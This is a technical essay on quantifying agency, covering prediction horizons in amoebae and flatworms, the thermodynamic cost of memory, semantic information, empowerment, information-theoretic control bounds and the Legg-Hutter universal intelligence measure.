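Another option is to divide the horizon by the average time between changes in the world. In the two flipping worlds, the food changes sides every 10 or every 100 steps on average, so horizons of 9 and 105 steps come to 0.9 and 1.05 average intervals. When flips are rare, the horizon at this threshold is about $1.07/p$ steps, so dividing by the average interval $1/p$ removes almost all of the effect of the flip rate. This only works if the world changes at a single pace, unlike a pond, where currents change in seconds and seasons change in months.

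No single unit is right for every comparison. A horizon in seconds is useful if it is reported with the cycle length and the environment, because readers can then convert it to other units.

### The amoeba and the flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, assign horizons to two real organisms. They define the horizon $H$ as the number of steps that an agent looks ahead, and calculate it from a time limit and a step length, rounding up:

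$$H = \lceil \tau_{max}/\Delta t \rceil$$

For *Dictyostelium*, Chis-Ciure and Levin set the time limit at about 0.33 seconds, which is how long cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across a cell 10 micrometres wide. They choose a step of 0.3 seconds to match the diffusion time and give $H \approx 1$, although rounding up would strictly give 2. For a flatworm regrowing its head, the limit is the roughly six hours that its stem cells spend in G2, the phase between copying their DNA and dividing. With a step of one second, that makes 21,600 steps. They call this "a four-order-of-magnitude expansion in predictive depth".

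The two horizons don't follow the same rule for choosing the step. The amoeba's step matches its delay, so its horizon had to be near 1. If the flatworm's step also matched its delay, the step would be six hours long and the horizon would also be 1. The choice of delay matters just as much. Using the 15 seconds between protrusions would give the amoeba a horizon of 50 steps, and using the nine minutes for which it holds a heading would give 1,800. For the flatworm, the same paper elsewhere gives about 30 hours for a full division cycle, which would raise the horizon from 22,000 steps to 108,000.

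More importantly, neither delay is evidence of prediction, because the time a process takes doesn't show how far ahead a system predicts. The diffusion time is how long a chemical takes to reach the far side of the cell. The six-hour phase shows that flatworm repair is slow.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate of the horizon an educated guess, and they argue that physical delays limit how far ahead a system can usefully predict. Such a limit, even if real, doesn't show that the system predicts anything. A direct test would be to expose amoebae to pulses of cyclic AMP in different rhythms and check whether a cell's internal state carries information about the next pulse that the current concentration doesn't. It is premature to say that the flatworm's horizon is 22,000 steps before anyone has done an equivalent test.

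### What useless memory costs

Memory that doesn't help with prediction has a physical price. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, derived it for a system in contact with a heat bath, such as a molecular machine in a cell, while an outside signal varies at random. Each time the signal changes, it shifts the system's energy levels and so does work on the system. The system then relaxes toward its new equilibrium. At any moment, its state carries some information $I_{mem}$ about the signal's present value and some information $I_{pred}$ about the next value. While the signal changes, the average amount of work lost beyond recovery is

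$$\langle W_{diss} \rangle = k_B T\,(I_{mem} - I_{pred})$$

$k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ is the temperature, and the information is in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Still and colleagues call the difference in brackets "useless nostalgia". The system loses further energy as it relaxes, so over a whole run the equation becomes an inequality, with the information terms added up over all the steps:

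$$I_{mem} - I_{pred} \le \frac{\langle W_{diss} \rangle}{k_B T}$$

If the agent in the flipping world were a system of this kind, it would have one bit about the present and 0.53 bits about the next step. The remaining 0.47 bits would require at least 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per step at room temperature. In the slower world, where the same bit stays useful for longer, the minimum is about 1.4 thousandths. A cell gets about 500 thousandths of an electronvolt from one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel, which is many times more than either minimum. The bound matters more for a single molecular machine than for a whole amoeba, and it can't be used to estimate the energy use of a chess program, whose hardware wastes far more than the minimum.

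Still and colleagues conclude that a system that keeps a memory and runs at the highest possible efficiency has to be predictive. Both conditions are necessary. A system that stores nothing wastes no energy on nostalgia (stored information that doesn't help predict the future), so pressure to save energy could just as well lead to forgetting. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) calls the result a powerful argument for the emergence of predictive agents, but the argument is incomplete without a reason for those systems to keep a memory.

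The derivation assumes that the system has no effect on the signal, so it does not cover most of what agents do. An amoeba crawling toward food, for example, changes the concentration it will sense next. *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of memory* (2017) generalises the finding to information engines, which are devices that use measurements to extract work. Energy efficiency again favours a memory that keeps only relevant information.

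### Which bits does an agent need?

A system can carry predictive information without using it. For example, a stone warmed by the sun carries a little information about tomorrow's weather, but nothing the stone does depends on that information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose counting only the information that a system needs to keep existing, which they call semantic information.

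One method tests whether a system's information about its environment helps it survive. Researchers separate the system from its environment, choose a period of time, and compare how well the system survives normally with how well it survives after they destroy the correlations between it and its environment. They measure survival, or "viability", by the system's entropy. A living bacterium can occupy only a tiny fraction of the arrangements open to its atoms, so a system that stays alive stays at low entropy.

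Rocks and hurricanes don't need information about their particular surroundings to persist. If someone swaps rocks between fields, they are no more likely to have turned to dust a year later, and a hurricane moved to a different patch of warm ocean lasts just as well for an hour. But if birds that have hidden food for the winter are moved to random forests, they can't find their stores, so more of them die.

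To find out how many bits a system needs, one blurs its information a little at a time and looks for the smallest amount that leaves its survival unharmed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert work this out for a simulated agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows exactly where it is, which is worth $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself. It doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places, only to know whether the food is far left, far right or close by. Those cases have probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6:

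$$-(0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.6\log_2 0.6) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

About 59 per cent of what the agent knows is meaningful by this definition. Information can also be harmful, as in a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it, which would live longer if someone scrambled its senses.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager, with expected lifetime as the measure of survival. The forager detects food within a distance $R$, heads for it, and picks up anything that comes within a shorter distance $r$. They added increasing error to its sense of direction and ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 levels of error. Lifetimes hardly changed at first and then dropped sharply. The drop begins when the forager starts to miss food at the edge of its range, which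 happens once each detection gives it fewer bits than

$$\log_2 \frac{\pi}{\arcsin(r/R)}$$

A forager that detects food at twice its collecting distance needs about 2.6 bits per detection. One that detects food at ten times that distance needs about 5 bits, since a small error in direction matters more over a longer trip. This threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, and it stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues tried three other search strategies. They caution that the full calculation, which includes every variable of the agent and its environment, may be intractable for realistic systems.

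As with the horizon, the world affects the result. In the same model, a forager surrounded by enough food survives almost indefinitely even with a useless sensor, so scrambling doesn't shorten its life. The result also depends on the chosen period, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest should lie, for humans, between a tenth of a second, our fastest reaction time, and a hundred years. They also propose that one might pick the period and the boundary that give the highest score, and treat any high-scoring system as an agent.

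This is a better measure for organisms than for machines. It would count the cleaning robot's knowledge of where its charger is, because the robot stops running without the charger, but not its knowledge of where the dirt is. It would not count the chess program's knowledge of the board at all, because scrambling that knowledge would make the program play nonsense but wouldn't threaten its existence. One could count winning as survival, but then the goal comes from outside the system, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function even in their own version. Low entropy also doesn't show that a system has remained the same system, since, as they note, a human and a rhinoceros both have it.

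### When an agent must have a model

All the measures so far describe what an agent's state contains at a given moment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the agent's policy, and proves that a sufficiently capable policy must contain a model of the environment. The model is an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that each action $a$ will take the world from state $s$ to state $s'$.

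The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two available actions, and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy. It accepts goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. One example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Then anyone who knows the policy can recover each probability with an error of at most

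$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent faces either-or goals. A capable agent has to choose the option more likely to succeed, or one nearly as likely, so its choices reveal the odds of success.

Suppose an action works half the time. If the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10. This limit rises to 0.14 if the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent would. It falls to 0.05 if the agent is optimal for goals of up to 201 steps. The limit is less informative for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.01 and the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, the limit is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may meet the conditions while knowing nothing about that outcome.

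Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. A second theorem shows that an agent that only pursues goals its next action can achieve can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy. Neither theorem strictly applies to the amoeba, because it doesn't accept a list of goals, though it resembles a short-sighted agent in that the protrusion model requires only the present gradient. The chess program also falls outside the assumptions, because it has one goal and faces opponents who may change their style.

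A world model in this sense also differs from predictive information. An agent could have a perfect model of a fair coin and still have zero bits of predictive information about the next toss. In the theorem's setting, the agent can see everything that matters about the present, so it may need no memory of past states. Its knowledge lies in how it would respond to every possible goal. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, and it doesn't cover cases where part of the world is hidden, as it is for nearly every organism.

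Richens and colleagues' theorem improves on the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the claim that anything that controls a system must model it. Richens and colleagues object that the older theorem only shows, under strong assumptions, that the controller's policy is deterministic. A deterministic policy doesn't require a model, since a controller that always takes the same action has one too.

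### Rules that change with experience

A preprint dated November 2025 asks for something stronger than memory. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, sort systems by how they transform their inputs:

- Class I systems have no memory. The output is the input, possibly scaled, plus noise. A simple reflex is an example.
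- Class II systems have an internal state and can transform the input more thoroughly, but they always do so by the same rule. An example is the memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done before.

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They look at internal processing because behaviour can mislead. The best poker player may lose on bad cards, and a system may imitate an agent without working like one. Rosenblueth and colleagues, by contrast, looked only at inputs and outputs. The Class III requirement also excludes many things that this literature calls agents. A chess program with fixed rules would not meet this requirement however well it played, while a weaker program that adjusted itself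 after each game would.

Thermostats show how hard the classes are to apply. The preprint lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but a bang-bang controller also switches fully on or fully off. An observer is also supposed to be able to work out a Class I system's input from its output, apart from noise, but knowing that the heating is on isn't enough to work out the exact temperature of a room.

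The line between Class II and Class III depends on what counts as the rule. For example, a chess program might adjust how it evaluates positions after every game. If the current evaluation is the rule, the rule changes and the program is in Class III. But if the evaluation is part of the program's internal state, the rule is the learning procedure, which never changes, so the program is in Class II. The test cannot settle whether a cell or program qualifies without a principled way to separate state from rule.

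## How can the reach of control be measured?

Control concerns information that flows from an agent's actions into the world, whereas memory and prediction concern information that flows from the world into the agent. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed measuring control as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later sensor readings. They wanted one quantity to cover sugar around a bacterium, status in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account, all of which give an agent more options.

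For an agent that takes $n$ actions starting at time $t$, empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n_t;\, S_{t+n})$$

$A^n_t$ is the sequence of $n$ actions, which the agent fixes in advance, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading when the sequence ends. The mutual information $I$ is how many bits the reading gives about which sequence the agent chose. It depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence, $p(a^n)$, so the formula takes the maximum over all possible $p(a^n)$. This maximum is a channel capacity.

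*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows why the maximum is necessary. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent picks among all 100 at random, it rarely takes the one that differs, and the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. If it takes that action half the time, the mutual information is one bit, which correctly reflects its two distinct options.

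When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Adding actions or sensor states therefore increases empowerment only if the agent can then bring about more of these readings.

### What the first papers computed

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), by the same three researchers, places a simulated agent on an endless grid with one box. The agent can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and it senses its own position and the box's. If the box is fixed, five-step empowerment ranges from 5.86 to 5.93 bits and is lower near the box, which blocks some routes. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, because the agent can finish in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment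 is 5.93 bits everywhere.

In a 10-by-10 maze, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. Positions with higher scores tended to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covers only ten moves. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that a very long horizon would remove these differences, because an agent able to reach all 100 positions from anywhere would always score $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits.

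Klyubin and colleagues also used an evolutionary algorithm to design sensors with up to 20 states for an agent near a signal source. At the source, the best design reached 4.32 bits of empowerment in four steps, which is the maximum for 20 states ($\log_2 20$). At a point 20 cells east and 20 cells north, the best design reached only 2.81 bits, because four steps there barely change the direction of the source. By the same reasoning, even an amoeba that crawls well would have zero empowerment if it sensed only concentration and the concentration were the same everywhere in its dish.

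### A robot and a chess program

Suppose the cleaning robot is on a large open floor divided into square cells, with the same five actions. After one step, it can be in its original cell or any of four others. Each further step adds a ring of cells, 8 for the second step, 12 for the third and so on. The total after $n$ steps is

$$1 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 4n = 2n^2 + 2n + 1$$

The robot can reach 5 cells after one step, or 2.32 bits, and 61 cells after five steps, or 5.93 bits. It has 3,125 possible five-step sequences, but many of them end in the same cell.

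The chess program has 20 possible opening moves as White, and each leads to a different position, so its one-step empowerment is 4.32 bits. Black's reply doesn't reduce this, because Black can't capture anything on the first move and White's move can still be identified from the board.

The program therefore scores two bits more than the robot, which means it can choose among four times as many outcomes in one step. But the definition does not make one chess move equivalent to one robot step. In three steps the robot can reach 25 cells, or 4.64 bits, which is more than the program scores for one move.

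The scores also don't reflect how much the outcomes matter. Most of the 20 opening moves make little difference to who wins. If the program's sensor reported only a win, a draw or a loss, its empowerment could not exceed $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, and would be zero against an opponent that always won. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of outcomes explicit with a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count, and the choice of matrix strongly affects the score.

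### The effect of cell size

Halving the width of the cells also raises the robot's score from 5.93 to 7.79 bits, even though its motors and range are unchanged. The journey that took five steps now takes ten, so the robot can finish in any of 221 cells. By coincidence, 7.79 bits is also the highest score in the experiment with the movable box, so a finer grid can raise a score as much as a new object to push.

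Halving the cell width twice reverses the comparison with chess. The robot's original one-cell journey then takes four steps and has 41 possible endpoints, worth 5.36 bits, which is more than the chess program's 4.32 bits even though the stretch of floor is the same. The chess figure can't be raised this way because the rules don't allow a piece to stop halfway between squares.

Each further halving adds about two bits, without limit. Salge and colleagues show that an agent with perfectly precise actions and sensors in a continuous, noiseless world can have infinite empowerment. A grid can also make an agent's control appear to vary between positions when it doesn't. In their example, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the experimenter rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have more control at 1.5, where a step left and a step right round to different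 numbers, than at 1.0, where both round to 1.

One remedy is to use the resolution of the agent's own sensors. If the robot can locate itself only to the nearest ten centimetres, dividing the floor into smaller cells adds nothing. This agrees with the original definition, since Klyubin and colleagues meant to count only control that the agent can perceive. They note that a neurosurgeon may see you make a particular neuron fire, but you won't know you have this control if you never perceive the result.

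A better sensor raises the score even if the agent's effect on the world stays the same, so a robot with a powerful arm and a poor camera may score lower than one with a weak arm and a good camera. Combining control and perception in this way makes sense for an agent's own decisions, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to know which robot can do more.

Sensor noise keeps the result finite only if there is also a limit on how strongly the agent can act. Salge and colleagues describe a common approximation in which an agent's influence splits into independent directions, each contributing $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma P)$ bits. Here $\sigma$ is how strongly actions affect the sensor in that direction, and $P$ is the power the agent puts into it. For example, one situation might have a single direction with $\sigma = 10$, and another might have two directions with $\sigma = 4$ each. With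 a total power of 0.5, the single direction gives more bits, 1.29 compared with 1.00. With a total power of 10, the two weaker directions give more, 4.39 compared with 3.33. Salge and colleagues found this kind of reversal in a simulated pendulum, where a ridge of high empowerment formed around the hanging position as the motor became stronger.

Another remedy is to compare changes in scores instead of absolute scores. The table shows the effect of starting the robot next to a long wall, which blocks nearly half of the cells it could otherwise reach.

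| Cell width | Steps | Bits in the open | Bits beside a wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5.93 | 5.17 | 0.76 |
| Half | 10 | 7.79 | 6.92 | 0.87 |
| Quarter | 20 | 9.72 | 8.78 | 0.93 |

As the cells shrink, both scores keep growing, but the difference between them approaches one bit, because a wall removes about half the outcomes at any resolution. Subtracting the scores is safer than dividing them, because their ratio approaches 1, which would make the wall seem hardly to matter.

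Trends also hold whatever the cell size. Doubling the number of steps adds about two bits on an open floor and about one in a narrow corridor. Such comparisons show how an agent's control changes with its situation, but not whether the robot has more control than the chess program.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment relative to a stated time horizon, resolution and energy cost, and proposes comparing systems by empowerment per joule. Stating these conditions lets other people repeat the calculation. A finer resolution still raises empowerment per joule, so dividing by energy doesn't stop the result from depending on the resolution chosen.

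### Choice, range and regulation

"Reach" can mean how many outcomes an agent can choose among, how far away its effects are still detectable, or how large a disturbance it can cancel. Empowerment measures choice. An agent may have a lot of choice but little range, or the reverse. A switch that turns a lighthouse on and off provides only one bit of choice, but sailors can see the effect 30 kilometres away. The cleaning robot has nearly six bits of choice in five steps, but nobody in the next street can detect its effects.

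An experimenter can measure range by replacing the agent's sensor with an instrument at a chosen distance and delay, then finding the furthest point at which the actions still carry more than a threshold amount of information. Shreesha and Levin's radius of influence in simulated embryos was a measure of this kind, though it was based on changes in other cells instead of bits.

Suppose the robot can leave a door open or closed, and each hour there is a 10 per cent chance that someone changes it. The door's state at first carries one bit of information about the robot's choice, and this information fades at the same rate as predictive information in the flipping world. With a threshold of 0.01 bits, the robot's influence on the door lasts nine hours.

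Range can be measured in units other than metres or hours. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2022) defines the distance between two states as the total effort of the actions that take an agent from one to the other. The distance may differ on the way back, for example if friction is greater in one direction. This gives the robot and the chess program distances in the same unit, but only if we accept that a chess move and a robot step take the same effort.

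Regulation, the ability to cancel disturbances, matters most for an agent whose goal is to keep something constant. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), relates it to the number of responses available. Suppose a house can face eight equally likely kinds of weather, each of which would produce a different indoor temperature if the heating stayed the same. A boiler that is either on or off can, at best, reduce the eight temperatures to four. Holding a single temperature takes at least eight settings. In bits,

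$$H(\text{outcome}) \ge H(\text{disturbance}) - H(\text{response})$$

With two settings, that is $3 - 1 = 2$ bits, or four equally likely temperatures.

Having enough responses is no use to an agent that can't tell which one to make. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, distinguish open-loop control, in which the controller acts without looking, from closed-loop control, in which it uses information about the system. Their bound, which first appeared in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* in 2000, is

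$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is how much a single action based on feedback reduces uncertainty about the system's state. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction possible without observing the system. $I(X;C)$ is the information that the controller's state $C$ carries about the system's initial state $X$. $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ can exceed $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ by at most $I(X;C)$, so each bit that the controller gathers allows at most one extra bit of reduction.

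A robot can sometimes reach a target without sensing its position. For example, a robot might be somewhere in a corridor five cells long, with a wall at each end and its charger in the middle. If it drives east for four steps and then west for two, it reaches the charger from any starting cell, because the east wall stops it at the same cell wherever it started. This removes all 2.32 bits of uncertainty about its position. On an open floor, the same sequence would move the robot by the same amount from every starting cell and remove no uncertainty, so the robot would need to sense where it was.

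Touchette and Lloyd's example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty without measuring the state. With a perfect sensor, it can remove the full bit of uncertainty. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, it gathers 0.53 bits of information and can remove the same amount of uncertainty, leaving the system in the wrong state one time in ten.

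The bound also applies to the amoeba whose heading carries 2 bits about the food's direction. If the cell turns without sensing, the food is equally likely to be in any direction relative to the cell's front, so turning can remove at most 2 bits of uncertainty. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) cites work showing a similar limit inside cells, where the number of signalling events limits how well a cell can control fluctuations in its molecule numbers.

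These are the most useful results in this area for comparing unlike agents, because they set limits in bits on what any controller can achieve. But a controller can lower entropy without regulating well. A house that is equally likely to be at 20 °C or 21 °C has one bit of uncertainty, and so does one that is equally likely to be at 20 °C or 0 °C. A heater that always produces 40 °C leaves no uncertainty but makes the house too hot. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to convex cost functions, which can penalise large errors more than small ones, though someone still has to set the goal by choosing the cost function.

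### Control without a goal

The main objection to empowerment as a measure of goal-directed capacity is that it measures how much control an agent has, not whether the agent uses it to pursue a goal. A chess program that plays random legal moves has the same empowerment in a given position as one that plays at championship level, because empowerment is calculated from the policy that carries the most information, whatever policy the program follows. Pursuing empowerment can even conflict with pursuing a goal. Checkmate ends the game and leaves the winning program with no moves, so its empowerment drops to zero. A program that always chose the position with the highest empowerment would therefore avoid winning. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek a goal state that has low empowerment.

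Empowerment agrees better with the goal when the robot needs to return to its charger. If the charger is against a wall, a fully charged robot beside it has a five-step empowerment of 5.17 bits, compared with 5.93 bits in the open. But a robot in the open with only enough battery for three more moves has 4.64 bits, so returning to the charger increases its empowerment. The measure agrees with the goal here because a flat battery removes options and five steps are enough to include the battery running out.

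Klyubin and colleagues reply that empowerment measures what an agent could do, not what it does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the formula's ideal behaviour to score a person's situation, not to predict what the person will do. The paper counts bits over a whole period so that the result is comparable with $\log_2 N$, the information needed to pick out one of $N$ equally likely goals. A person who can reliably bring about any of eight distinct outcomes must have at least 3 bits of empowerment. But having 3 bits doesn't mean a person can achieve eight goals they care about, since the bits may come from control over outcomes they have no use for.

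This reply is adequate if the aim is to measure capacity for control, but it implies that empowerment, in its original form, describes an agent's body and surroundings more than its cognition. Finding out what an agent is trying to achieve requires a different method, based on its behaviour.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give a more general definition that can take the agent's own limits into account. They also define a matching quantity, plasticity, for how much an agent's observations influence its actions:

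$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d}) \qquad \mathfrak{P} = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d})$$

$A$ stands for actions, $O$ for observations, and the subscripts mark any two stretches of time. The arrow means the formula counts only influence running forward in time from one to the other, which allows for the agent reacting to what it sees along the way. $\Lambda$ is the set of policies under consideration, and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of environments.

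Limiting $\Lambda$ to policies that fit the agent's memory and computing power can lower the agent's empowerment, so the measure starts to reflect cognition. Limiting it to the one policy the agent follows is too strict. A chess program that always plays the same move after the same history would then score zero, lower than a program that plays at random, because its moves add no information beyond the history.

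Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity (how much its environment can influence it) equals the environment's empowerment (how much it can influence the agent), and the reverse. In a two-player game, for example, each player's empowerment equals the other's plasticity. Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximise both its plasticity and its empowerment over the same period, because their sum can't exceed a limit set by how much information the actions and observations can carry.

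One illustration of the tradeoff between control and learning is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse learns the most from watching it. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing new. In the rooms between, the more control it has, the less new information it gets. An agent can still alternate between learning and control.

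Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. Even a simple reflex with no memory could pass this test if its responses were slightly random and affected what it sensed next. Kagan and colleagues would exclude such a reflex because it never changes its own rule.

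## Can agents be compared by their success across many environments?

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, score agents by what they achieve, summed over every environment that a computer could simulate. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, this becomes

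$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-C(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\mu$ is an environment. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which ranges from 0 to 1. $C(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments. Legg and Hutter call the sum, $\Upsilon$, the agent's universal intelligence.

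### Reward and program length

The agent receives a numerical reward with each observation, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter used rewards, as animal trainers use treats, because they couldn't assume that every agent understands instructions.

In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. A player who always guesses one head then has an expected total reward of 0.5, while one who picks at random among zero, one and two has 0.33.

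The shrinking rewards add up to at most 1, as Legg and Hutter require of every environment. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but an agent that discounts by 5 per cent per step has no reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want to build such a planning limit into a definition of intelligence.

They also need to weight the environments unequally, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. If the shortest program for the coin game has 20 bits, the game adds less than half a millionth to even the best player's score.

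Legg and Hutter favour short programs because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to expect 10, and they weight environments so that agents that reason this way do better on average.

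*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. I think the objection has some merit. The razor is a sensible strategy for an agent that doesn't know what environment it is in, but that doesn't show that real environments resemble those generated by randomly chosen short programs. For example, an amoeba lives in soil, which would take a very long program to simulate.

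A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Their measure assigns it a low weight because its program is long, even though doing nothing is a perfect policy.

### Which agents score well?

Legg and Hutter can't calculate $\Upsilon$ for any real agent, but they can rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random generally does badly. An agent does better if it keeps a table of the reward that followed each action after each observation, and usually picks the action with the best record.

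This agent fails in an environment that rewards it only when its action differs from its previous one, because its table doesn't include its own past actions. An agent whose table covers the last two steps can learn to alternate. Both agents fail on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a larger reward. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the total reward of resting for two steps, but only an agent that adds up the next two rewards will choose to climb. Each agent in this series should have a higher $\Upsilon$ than the one before.

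Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below even the first table-keeping agent. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue fails at almost everything else. Legg and Hutter accept this result because they want to measure generality. They are less sure about the score of humans, whose brains are specialised for information from human senses, and suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as high.

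AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by program length, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer can calculate the weights.

The sum is impossible to compute for the same reason. To show that a 50-bit program is the shortest one for some environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running, and no general method can determine whether they will stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe $\Upsilon$ as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

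Legg and Hutter suggest estimating an agent's overall success by testing it in a sample of environments, or in one environment after another, starting with those defined by the shortest programs. The second method requires the tester to reset the agent between environments so that it can't learn their order, which is possible with a chess program but not with an amoeba.

### One bit can reverse a ranking

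A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine lengthens any program by at most a constant number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. A hundred extra bits hardly matter in a program of a million bits, but short programs dominate the score, and a small change in their length can reverse the ranking of two agents.

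Suppose agents A and B do equally well everywhere except in these three environments:

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

On machine 1, A leads:

$$A: 2^{-2} \times 1 = 0.25 \qquad B: 2^{-3} \times 0.9 + 2^{-3} \times 0.9 = 0.225$$

On machine 2, B leads by a wide margin:

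$$A: 2^{-3} \times 1 = 0.125 \qquad B: 2^{-2} \times 0.9 + 2^{-3} \times 0.9 \approx 0.34$$

The agents are unchanged, and each program's length has changed by at most one bit. A difference of ten bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can reverse even the most extreme rankings. They describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. If a new reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

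Leike and Hutter also show that almost any agent can be ranked near the top. For any policy that a computer can carry out, they construct an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, then gives no further reward. If the measure gives this environment enough weight, the policy gets close to the best possible score, even if the policy is to do nothing. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

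### Fixing the machine

Legg and Hutter noticed the problem in 2007. They proposed limiting the complexity of the reference machine, and expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt ranked machines by how easily other machines could simulate them, but it failed because the calculation never settles on a ranking.

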